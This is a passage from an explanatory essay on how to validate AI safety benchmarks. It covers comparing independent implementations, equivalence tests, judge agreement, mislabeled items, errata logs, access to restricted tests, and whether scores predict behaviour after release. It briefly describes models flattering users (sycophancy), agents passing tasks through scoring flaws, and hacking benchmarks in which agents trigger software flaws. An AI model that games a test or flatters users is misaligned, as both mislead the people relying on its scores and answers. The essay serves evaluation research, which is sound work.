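This result doesn't show which team is wrong, or whether either is. The next step is to audit the specification along with both programs. A gap of 3.0 points is 15 responses per run, so the auditors can read every response that the two judges labeled differently. Suppose most of them name a poison without explaining how to make it. Team B counted these as harmful and team A didn't, and the specification allows both readings. The specification then needs a sentence and an example to show which reading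 is correct. If the auditors find a bug instead, the team responsible fixes its code and the specification can stay as it is.

Then both teams run their versions again. Suppose A still averages 12.2%, B now averages 12.6%, and the runs are spread about as widely as before. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is well within the limit. The retest should include a model that neither team has tried, because team B now knows which score it is supposed to get on the first model.

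Subtracting the difference in averages, as the IETF's testers sometimes did, would have hidden the fault. Each of B's original scores is exactly 3.0 points above A's corresponding score, so the correction would have made the two columns identical. Geib and colleagues give an example in which one product's delays are about 1.55 milliseconds longer than the other's. The products clearly fail the comparison before the subtraction and pass after it. The subtraction is reasonable when the testers know what causes the difference, such as one product sending larger packets. In a benchmark, the comparison should detect a constant difference in the harm rate, so the rules should forbid the correction.

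A weakness of this limit is that a noisier implementation makes it looser. In one packet-loss test, NetProbe's six streams recorded between 105 and 181 lost packets out of 1,200, a range of more than six percentage points. With that range as the same-implementation error, a second product could have been six points off and still passed. A benchmark body should therefore cap the same-implementation error. A team whose runs vary too much would have to average more of them before comparing its results with another team's.

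### How much models vary between tries

The same-implementation error depends on the model as well as the harness, and some models vary far more between runs than others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that are easy for people. It estimated how often each model would be right on one try, on all of four tries, and on at least one of four.

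| Model | One try (%) | All of four tries (%) | At least one of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 95.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 83.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always got the same result when a question was repeated, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often didn't. A limit based on repeated runs of one model would be useless for the other, so the teams need to measure same-implementation error separately for each model they compare.

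The exam doesn't measure safety, and the amount of variation may not be typical because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong. Their method is still useful for safety tests, because an average can hide important differences. Suppose that in one implementation, a model always gives harmful help on 12% of prompts and never on the rest. In another, it gives harmful help 12% of the time on every prompt. The harm rate is 12% in both. But a user who tries each prompt four times would get harmful help at least once on 12% of prompts in the first case and about 40% in the second (1 − 0.88⁴). At least one implementation must be wrong, and comparing the averages won't show that.

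Strict scoring rules also magnify small differences. The strictest score in the exam requires all 16 tries to be correct, four on each of four related questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on this score. For Claude Fable 5.1, refusals, cut-off responses and harness errors made up about 2% of tries, but counting them as correct would raise its strict score from 49.7% to 54.7%. Two teams that agree closely on single tries may therefore get very different results under a rule such as "safe only if the model refuses every time". They should set the margin for the score that people will use.

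Rerunning one program also doesn't measure differences between versions of a test. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from psychology for this distinction. Test–retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of one test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that should measure the same thing. In their experiment, they had a model choose repeatedly between a fixed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and worked out the fixed number at which it had no preference.

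For Claude Opus 5, this number had a standard deviation of 0.3 tokens when the prompt stayed the same. But it changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the choices together or one at a time, more than such random variation would normally produce. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four leading models, but its table shows the opposite. The number hardly changed in either respect for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

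Repeated runs of one implementation measure only test–retest variation, but a second implementation is a parallel form of the test and can also differ systematically. The systematic allowance has to cover that difference. It should be based on causes the teams have measured, like the half a millisecond that the IETF testers allowed for clock error. It should also be small. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that changing how a program extracted answers raised one model's score on a math test from 23.2% to 56.6%, with exactly the same model output. If the allowance were large enough to cover that gap, almost any two implementations would count as agreeing.

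### Failing to find a difference

The Anderson–Darling test and more familiar significance tests take agreement between two implementations as the null hypothesis, and with too little data they rarely reject it. For example, if A labels 6 of 50 responses harmful (12%) and B labels 10 of another 50 (20%), a standard test finds no significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 20 points. B's true rate could be 20 points higher than A's, so the test result doesn't show that the implementations are equivalent.

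The usual remedy is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. The teams choose a margin, say 2 points. They use one test to try to rule out that B's rate is at least 2 points above A's, and the other to try to rule out that it is at least 2 points below. If both succeed, they can conclude, with a small risk of error, that the rates differ by less than 2 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof, so that researchers have to demonstrate equivalence. A small sample makes these tests harder to pass, which removes the incentive the IETF's tests created to keep samples small.

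The teams can calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% chance of error.

| 90% interval for B minus A (points) | Verdict with a margin of ±2 points |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 1.1 | Equivalent |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | Equivalent, though B is probably a little higher |
| −1.8 to 2.6 | Undecided; collect more data |
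| 2.3 to 3.7 | Not equivalent |

The top row is the retest of A and B in the worked example, and the bottom row is their original comparison, if only the variation between runs counts. An ordinary significance test would reject the result in the second row. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, gives a real example of the second row. Four of its 12 models had detectably different scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the margin of 10.

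A margin of 10 points would be far too wide for most safety tests, since it would treat harm rates of 3% and 12% as equal. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* gives better reasons for its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. For a safety benchmark, the margin should depend on the decision the score supports. If a company will release a model with a harm rate of 10% but not 13%, two implementations that differ by 3 points could lead to opposite decisions. For rare harms, even a 2-point margin may be too wide, because a rate of 2.5% is five times as high as 0.5%.

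Another approach is to report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this because it had more than 11,000 pairs of trials, enough to detect effects too small to matter. For the retest of A and B, the smallest margin would be about 1.1 points. Readers could then apply their own standard. Every comparison report should include this number, but it can't replace a margin chosen in advance. Without one, the teams could declare any result good enough.

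TOST also makes better use of the IETF's repeated runs. Variation between runs widens the limit in the IETF's formula, but in TOST it widens the confidence interval, which makes agreement harder to establish. A benchmark body should keep the repeated runs and agree on a margin in advance, then use TOST to decide whether the implementations agree.

### How many prompts the comparison needs

Two teams may have to use separate sets of prompts, perhaps because each keeps its own set secret. If the harm rate is near 12% and the margin is 2 points, each team then needs about 1,430 prompts, even if the observed difference is exactly zero. The calculation, for one run per team, is

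n = 1.645² × 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.02² ≈ 1,430

The comparison can't succeed with fewer than 1,430 prompts, because the 90% interval is then wider than the margin. Even with exactly 1,430, it would almost always fail, because two equally good implementations will usually differ by at least a response or two.

Testing both implementations on the same prompts takes fewer prompts. The sample size then depends on the share of prompts on which they disagree, which replaces 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 in the formula. Singh used this method to publish tables of sample sizes for checking whether a compressed model performs as well as the original. The tables are meant to give an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference. But the formula seems to allow for failure on only one side of the margin, and a comparison can fail on either side, so the real chance is about 60%. The last column below corrects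 for this.

| Design, with a margin of ±2 points | Fewest prompts that could pass | Prompts for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, harm rate near 12% | 1,430 per team | 4,520 per team |
| Same prompts, disagreement on 8.8% of them | 600 | 1,880 |

By this calculation, the 500 prompts in the worked example are too few. The earlier interval of −0.3 to 1.1 included only the variation between runs, which is correct if the benchmark will always consist of those 500 prompts. If they are a sample of the dangerous requests people might make, or if the organizers plan to replace them, the choice of prompts adds uncertainty. One run of each implementation could then give an interval of −1.8 to 2.6, which falls in the undecided row of the table of verdicts. The specification should state whether the teams claim to agree on these 500 prompts or on other prompts too, because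 the same data could pass them on one claim and fail them on the other.

Few people do any of this now. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

### Equal totals and different responses

Suppose that in a typical run after the retest, A labels 61 of the 500 responses harmful and B labels 63. The rates are nearly equal, at 12.2% and 12.6%, but only 40 responses are on both lists. A alone flags another 21 and B alone flags another 23, so the judges agree on fewer than half of the 84 responses that at least one of them labeled harmful.

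The overall agreement still looks high. The judges give the same label to 456 of the 500 responses, or 91%, mostly because both accept the many harmless ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement with the agreement expected if each judge had handed out the same number of labels at random:

kappa = (0.912 − 0.783) / (1 − 0.783) ≈ 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kelly and colleagues had two models sort the exam's wrong answers by cause, and the models chose the same cause 84% of the time. That is lower than the 91% for A and B, but kappa was 0.81 because having many causes to choose from made chance agreement much less likely. A specification that required "90% agreement" would have accepted A and B and rejected this better pair of judges.

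Differences that cancel out are common. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model with a test. The two versions scored exactly the same in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Some of the disagreement between A and B may come from variation in the model's responses. The teams can check this by comparing two runs of A. If each run produces about 61 harmful responses and 54 of them are on the same prompts, the runs disagree on only about 14 prompts, compared with 44 for A and B. A cleaner method is to have both judges label the same saved responses, which removes the model's variation entirely.

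If the judges disagree about which responses are harmful, their equal totals are partly luck. Suppose A's judge is stricter about fraud and B's is stricter about poisons. A new model that helps with fraud more often but refuses every question about poisons would get a worse score from A than from B, even though they had agreed on the first model. This is a good reason to compare the implementations on several models and publish each result separately, since averaging could hide the disagreement again. For each category of harm, the report should also include a table showing how many responses were flagged by both, only A, only B, or neither, so that the authors know which part of the specification to clarify.

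## Correcting errors, removing unused parts and opening restricted tests

Two implementations can agree and both be wrong, because they use the same questions and answers. If the specification lists a harmless request as dangerous, every team that follows it will repeat the mistake. The IETF's second criterion does not cover this mistake, because it applies only to errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones. A benchmark body needs a broader rule that also covers faults in the questions, answers and scoring.

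### What auditors have found

Some benchmarks give good scores to programs that do nothing useful. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed scoring and seven had flawed tasks. On the airline tasks in TAU-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The empty responses succeeded because some customers asked for impossible things, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and doing nothing counted as the right outcome. When Zhu and colleagues used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

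Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found a similar shortcut in a safety benchmark. MSSBench gives a model a photograph and a request, and tests whether the model recognizes that the situation is dangerous. In one case, a user asks for camera settings for photographing trains while standing on the track. In the 1,200 chat cases, the photographs of dangerous situations tended to be larger files. A rule that labeled every image with a side longer than 640 pixels "unsafe" was right 82.3% of the time. Only one of seven commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher (88.4%).

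Barrios and Barrios then built a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. Opus 5.5 stayed first with 92.0%, while Muse Spark 1.3 dropped from second to fourth, though the set is too small to separate models within 4.5 points of each other. A score of 80% on the original set is poor evidence that a model understood the scene, although none of this proves that the commercial models were relying on image size.

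CyberGym, another hacking test, can give an agent credit for triggering the wrong software flaw. Each task describes a known flaw, and the agent must write an input that triggers it. The input passes if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. However, the repaired version may also contain fixes for other flaws, so an input that triggers one of those can pass too. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of them. They also checked which flaws the model GLM-5.3 had triggered. Counting only the intended ones lowered its score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Language models made many of these judgments, and Ding and Wu say the verdicts on individual inputs still need independent checks.

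Which of the two scores is better depends on the claim it is meant to support. An input that triggers a different flaw doesn't reproduce the intended one, but it is still evidence of hacking ability, so a company worried about misuse might reasonably prefer the higher score.

Checking items one at a time can miss a mistake in what the labels mean. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test's labels recorded only whether each answer was correct. A small model got 44 of 50 questions wrong even when the user had expressed no opinion, so most of what looked like sycophancy was the model not knowing the answer.

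The error rates in tests of expert knowledge are even higher. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organizers ran their own check and found that experts disagreed with about 18%. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, accepting 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. Some of that gain may be artificial, because Zhai and colleagues used language models' answers as evidence in deciding what to repair, although human experts had the final say.

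Epoch AI audited its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and found errors in 42% of the 350 problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. Scores then rose for all models but the rankings stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Similar rankings are enough for readers who only want to know which model is best, but safety decisions usually depend on whether a score crosses a threshold, and a fault that shifts every model's score by the same amount can change all of those decisions. Rankings are not always stable either. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that weak tests had made 24% of the top 50 places on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect.

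### A 5% error rate near the top of the scale

Suppose a test has 500 items with yes-or-no labels, and 25 of the labels (5%) are wrong. A perfect model would disagree with all 25 and score 95%. But a model that agreed with all 25 wrong labels and failed 25 of the correctly labeled items would also score 95%, and its true accuracy would be 90%. The score alone can't distinguish the two models. The table gives the possible range of true accuracy for several scores.

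| Measured score | Measured failure rate | Possible true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 35% to 45% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% to 15% |
| 95% | 5% | 0% to 10% |
| 98% | 2% | 3% to 7% |

At 60%, the wrong labels hardly affect the conclusion that the model fails often. At 95%, the model may be flawless or may fail one item in ten. At 98%, the measured failure rate is lower than the true rate can be, because a model can only reach that score by agreeing with at least 15 wrong labels, perhaps because it saw them in training or shares the labelers' misconception.

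Wrong labels also make comparisons between strong models less reliable. On a 500-item test, a model that scores 96% has ten more items marked correct than one that scores 94%. If the higher-scoring model matched five more of the wrong labels than the other, the two are equally accurate. If it matched six more, it is the less accurate model.

When a good model appears to fail, the test item is often faulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models on a set of image benchmarks were on images auditors had flagged as mislabeled. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 coding problems that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of them.

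An audit of only the tasks that models fail will miss faults that help models pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tasks were probably too easy because their tests did not check the whole feature. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

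Auditors should therefore check a random sample that includes items the models passed, or check every item if the test is small. To estimate an error rate to within two percentage points, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) needed about 1,400 checks for a collection of 30,908 labeled images in which 8% of the labels were wrong. For a test of 500 prompts, checking them all is simpler.

Software can help find suspicious items but is a poor way to estimate how many there are. For RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, an automated method estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong, while human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) explains that the method relied on a model trained on the same labels, so the model had learned their mistakes. The human review took seven people about two years.

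Checking a benchmark before release takes less work than correcting it afterwards. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark of 1,000 records of agents at work, reports a review of every record before release. The review changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of harm. All five reviewers belonged to the benchmark's own team, so an outside check might have found more errors.

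Before promoting a benchmark, the body should require a published estimate of the item error rate and forbid claims that are more precise than the estimate supports. If a company promises a failure rate below 1% on 500 items, it must have fewer than five failures, so three wrong labels could decide whether it has kept the promise.

### A public errata log

FrontierMath already has something close to an errata log. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organization found faults in two of its 48 hardest private problems. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI reran that problem on every model that had scored over 10%.

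This was a sensible response with two weaknesses. Models that scored 10% or less were not tested on the corrected problem. The version number also went from 1.1.3 to 1.1.4, the same small step as for a routine software upgrade the day before, although two problems out of 48 can change a score by about four points.

For each fault, a log should give the item's number, the date of the report, a description, the affected scores before and after the correction, and a status. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) uses "fixed" and "unfixed, acknowledged", which helps keep known problems visible. A third status, "disputed", would suit cases like the 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If the item is secret, the log can give its number and the type of fault without quoting it.

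The rule below is one way to decide what should follow a correction.

| Correction | Version | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer documentation that affects no score | 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 | Remain valid |
| Wrong label or scoring bug, with the prompts unchanged | 1.0 to 1.1 | Teams rescore their saved responses |
| Changed prompt, tool or time limit | 1.1 to 1.2 | Teams rerun the affected items on every listed model |
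| Enough corrected items to move a score by the agreed margin | 1.2 to 2.0 | Teams rerun the whole test and compare their implementations again |

With 500 prompts and a margin of two points, the last row applies once ten items have changed since the previous comparison. Counting the changes together stops many small fixes from turning the benchmark into a different test under the same version. Under a similar rule from Housley and colleagues, a significant revision may need more experience before it can advance. Here, a benchmark would keep its level after a major revision only if the new comparison succeeded.

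Any company that relied on an old score should also hear about a correction that moves its model across a threshold. Otherwise, a release decision may still depend on the error even if the log is accurate.

### Parts that nobody runs

The IETF's third criterion is about unused features that make a protocol much harder to build. Every extra category, language or metric in a benchmark suite adds work for a second team implementing it. Few people publish figures on which parts others use, but individual projects give some idea. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, using 300 items from InjecAgent and only the 100 AgentDojo items set in a workplace chat service. CyberGym has four levels that give the agent increasing amounts of information, but Level 1 is the main one and the only one Ding and Wu ran.

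Running part of a suite to save money is reasonable, but quoting the result under the name of the whole suite is misleading. Maturity levels should therefore apply only to the parts that both teams have run. If a suite covers ten languages and the teams compared results only in English, it should be provisional in English and a draft in the other nine. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) supports this caution, since it found that counting the risks a benchmark covers overstates how deeply the benchmark tests them.

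Popularity is a bad guide to which metrics to remove. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of agents' behavior are unsafe, and its headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that calls everything unsafe gets

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of records that really are unsafe. In R-Judge p is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of 21 real models. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognized 97% of the harmless records, but its F1 was only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, gives the useless program 0.5, the same as guessing. A body that deleted the less popular metric could end up keeping the worse one.

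Removing unused categories of harm requires even more care. Engineers usually ignore a protocol feature because they don't need it, but a developer may skip a category of harm because the test is expensive or the result might be embarrassing, and neither is a reason to delete the category.

Yu and colleagues recommend treating risk as likelihood times severity, which can justify keeping a category that hardly anyone asks about. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns petty fraud, one in ten million seeks help with a dangerous pathogen, and a model helps with 5% of each. The model then helps with fraud 10,000 times as often. If helping with a pathogen request does a million times as much harm, the pathogen category accounts for 100 times as much expected harm. The severity figure is a guess, but it would have to be 100 times too high for fraud to matter as much.

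Such a category could become a separate module with its own maturity level, a named maintainer and a fixed schedule of runs. Categories that duplicate others, or whose harms are both rare and minor, can be removed.

### Two separate ways in

The fourth criterion requires two independent, successful uses of the licensing process when a standard depends on controlled technology. A benchmark might similarly depend on hidden prompts, hazardous biology questions or a proprietary model. The equivalent rule would require two evaluators to get access through a published process, complete the test and publish their results without needing the owner's approval. The evaluators could not share staff or owners with each other or with the test's owner.

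FrontierMath would not meet this rule on its published terms alone. OpenAI commissioned the 300 original problems and owns them. Under the agreement described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written consent to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 held-back problems. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of the contributing mathematicians had expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

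Epoch AI created the benchmark, so it can't count as an outside user. A second evaluator would need the consent of a company whose models are on the leaderboard.

There are good reasons to keep test questions and answers secret. Once they are public, developers may train on them, even by accident. A collection of verified answers about growing a pathogen could also help somebody grow one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) avoided this danger by banning questions about weapons of mass destruction, but a test of whether models help with such weapons has to include them.

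However, secret tests get less scrutiny. Humanity's Last Exam, most of which is public, appeared in January 2025, and outsiders had challenged its answers by September. FrontierMath's private problem set dates from February 2025, and Epoch AI did not release its full correction until June 2026. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since FrontierMath's problems are harder to check, but few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have checked them.

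One compromise is a sealed test service, in which an independent host keeps the questions, runs the model and returns only scores. The model's developer should not be the host, because testing a model through its developer's own service reveals the questions to the developer. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it on another company's servers. Those servers failed so often that Epoch AI used only a random sample of 100 of the easier problems, which made the result less precise.

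A sealed service protects the questions but also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Barrios and Barrios needed the image files to discover the size shortcut, and Ding and Wu needed CyberGym's source code and crash reports. At least one independent auditor must therefore be allowed to read every item under a confidentiality agreement, and to publish the error rate and the types of fault.

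For a hazardous biology benchmark, the owner could publish harmless questions in the same format so a second team could build and debug its harness without seeing the dangerous ones. Two vetted groups, perhaps a government institute and a university laboratory, could then each run their own harness on the real questions at a secure site. Biologists from at least one group would check the answers.

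It takes less work for the owner to share most of the items with developers and hold back the rest. A model that does much better on the shared items has probably trained on them. This method only detects large differences, because if a model scores about 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 12 points between 250 shared problems and 50 held-back ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an even smaller split, in which OpenAI had access to 28 of the hardest problems and Epoch AI held back 20. For a model scoring near 50% on those problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 29 points.

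A provider may suspend an account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests to its proprietary model, so evaluators need a written exemption. They also need a fixed model version and the freedom to publish. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4, xAI paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, but Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over what it published. Payment of this kind need not disqualify an evaluator if both sides disclose it.

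An owner could still satisfy the rule by admitting two friendly evaluators and turning everyone else away. The owner should therefore publish the number of applications, how long each decision took and the reasons for any refusals.

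## Gathering operational experience and checking what a score predicts

Suppose the refusal test has passed its comparison and its authors have corrected the faulty items. Two teams now get the same refusal rate for the same model, but nobody knows whether that rate predicts how the model will respond to real users. The IETF uses operational experience to answer the corresponding question for protocols. People who run a mail protocol soon learn whether messages arrive, how the software handles broken connections, and which features nobody needs.

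People who run a benchmark usually have nothing to compare the score with. If a model scores 95% on the refusal test, somebody would have to count how often the released model helped with dangerous requests to find out whether 95% was a good score. Without that count, running the test more times would not show how accurate it is.

### What benchmark developers know about use

The five developers of safety benchmarks interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) often did not know how others used their work, or whether anyone did. Four worked in industry and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Each interview lasted about an hour. One developer had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but still couldn't tell whether any company had adopted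 it.

The industry developers did test for safety at work, and the results informed decisions. But they relied on internal methods such as user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) rather than on published benchmarks. One of the five suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity. Another worried that the scores give developers a false sense of safety.

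The interviews show that someone can publish a safety benchmark and get almost no feedback. They can't show how common this is, because Li and colleagues spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own contacts and social media. They also had to take these people's accounts on trust. The benchmarks may still have been used, since a company can download a test without telling its developers.

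That lack of feedback affects the quality of the tests. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. Another had planned to maintain his, but lost the incentive when he couldn't tell whether anybody was using it. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect the missing information. A promotion rule that required reports from users would also give authors a reason to ask for them.

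### Runs, decisions and predictions

Users of a benchmark can offer three kinds of evidence. They may have run the test many times, made different decisions because of it, or found that its scores predicted how models behaved after release.

Frequent runs show that other people can afford and operate the test, and they give everyone more chances to notice bugs. But a popular test can also spread a mistake. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has one part with ambiguous questions, which a biased model answers with a stereotype. Another part supplies enough information to answer correctly, so it mostly tests comprehension, and BBQ includes it only for contrast. Yet *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, reported results from the comprehension part as evidence of safety.

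Decisions based on a score are better evidence, because somebody trusted the score enough to act on it, though that trust may be misplaced. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include scores on "challenging prompts", real conversations that earlier models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company also uses these scores in launch decisions.

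In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked whether the scores predicted which kinds of bad behavior would become more or less common after a release. Among behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The published percentages imply only 13 comparisons, so the true figure could be much higher. The prompts are also meant to stress models, not to forecast trends. Still, a promotion body that counted only decisions would have rated this test highly without learning that it might predict little.

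Acting on scores can also prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to check them. If a company holds back every model that refuses fewer than 90% of the prompts, nobody learns how those models would have behaved in use. The models it releases all have similar scores, so even a good test may seem unrelated to how models behave in use. A promotion body could ask for outcomes from models released before the threshold existed, or from limited use inside the company.

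A benchmark should therefore become a standard only if its scores predict real behavior. Outside runs should be a minimum condition, and the body should use the record of decisions to choose which predictions to check. If companies use the refusal test to choose between two models, the test has to rank them correctly. If they use a fixed threshold, it has to predict how often a model near that threshold will give harmful help. Even if many people run a test and act on its results, it should stay provisional if nobody has checked it against real behavior.

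### Exact agreement on the wrong quantity

The main objection to the two-implementation rule is that both teams can measure the wrong thing and agree exactly. The Brier score is a good example because its formula leaves almost nothing to interpretation. Researchers use it to measure calibration, meaning whether a model is as accurate as it is confident. For a model that always states the same confidence *c* and is right with frequency *p*, the average score is

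Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. The part before the plus sign is the calibration error, and the rest depends only on accuracy. Suppose model X is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time. Its score is 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Model Y is 80% sure of every answer and right 97% of the time, which gives 0.029 + 0.029 = 0.058. Y gets the better score, although X's confidence is exactly right and Y's is 17 points too low.

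Any two competent teams would compute the same Brier score and calibration error for a model. Ren and colleagues found that across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error by itself had a correlation of only 0.20. A company could therefore use the Brier score to present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one, even though independent implementations of the score would agree.

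Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and looked for it by testing 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most from model to model (the first principal component). This score captured 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which ranges from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite). On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

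| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past its training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
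| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

By the paper's count, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. For comparison, the average correlation among the ability tests was 0.68.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The models included a tiny Qwen model and Llama-3 70B, which is 140 times larger. This wide range tends to raise correlations, because large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything. Release decisions usually concern models of similar ability, and for those a safety benchmark might be more informative than the table suggests. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlations as training methods change.

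A high correlation with capability can also mean two things. TruthfulQA may just test general knowledge, or more capable models may be less likely to mislead people. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. That is sensible advice for researchers, but the score can still be useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot, because the hospital wants fewer false answers whether or not they result from general capability.

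A correlation with capability should therefore not rule out promotion, but authors should have to report it and show that their benchmark predicts behavior better than a general ability score does. This applies to negative correlations too. Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, since more capable models do worse on it. But reversing the capability ranking of these 26 models would have been enough to guess most of their WMDP ranking. WMDP is more useful for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

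The broader question is construct validity, or how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Yu and colleagues examined this in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. Only 79 (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. Most (143, or 68%) tested only isolated, single-turn exchanges, although real users often carry on a conversation, and 170 (81%) tested only for known risks in situations fixed in advance. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicating trends, not as exact measurements.

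Many safety scores have been described as proxies for proxies. Benchmark developers first turn an idea such as harm into a set of prompts, then reduce the responses to a number. A toxicity score may fall by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23, but nobody has shown that users' exposure to harm halves too. MEDFAIR is an exception because it links measures of fairness to established measures of clinical performance.

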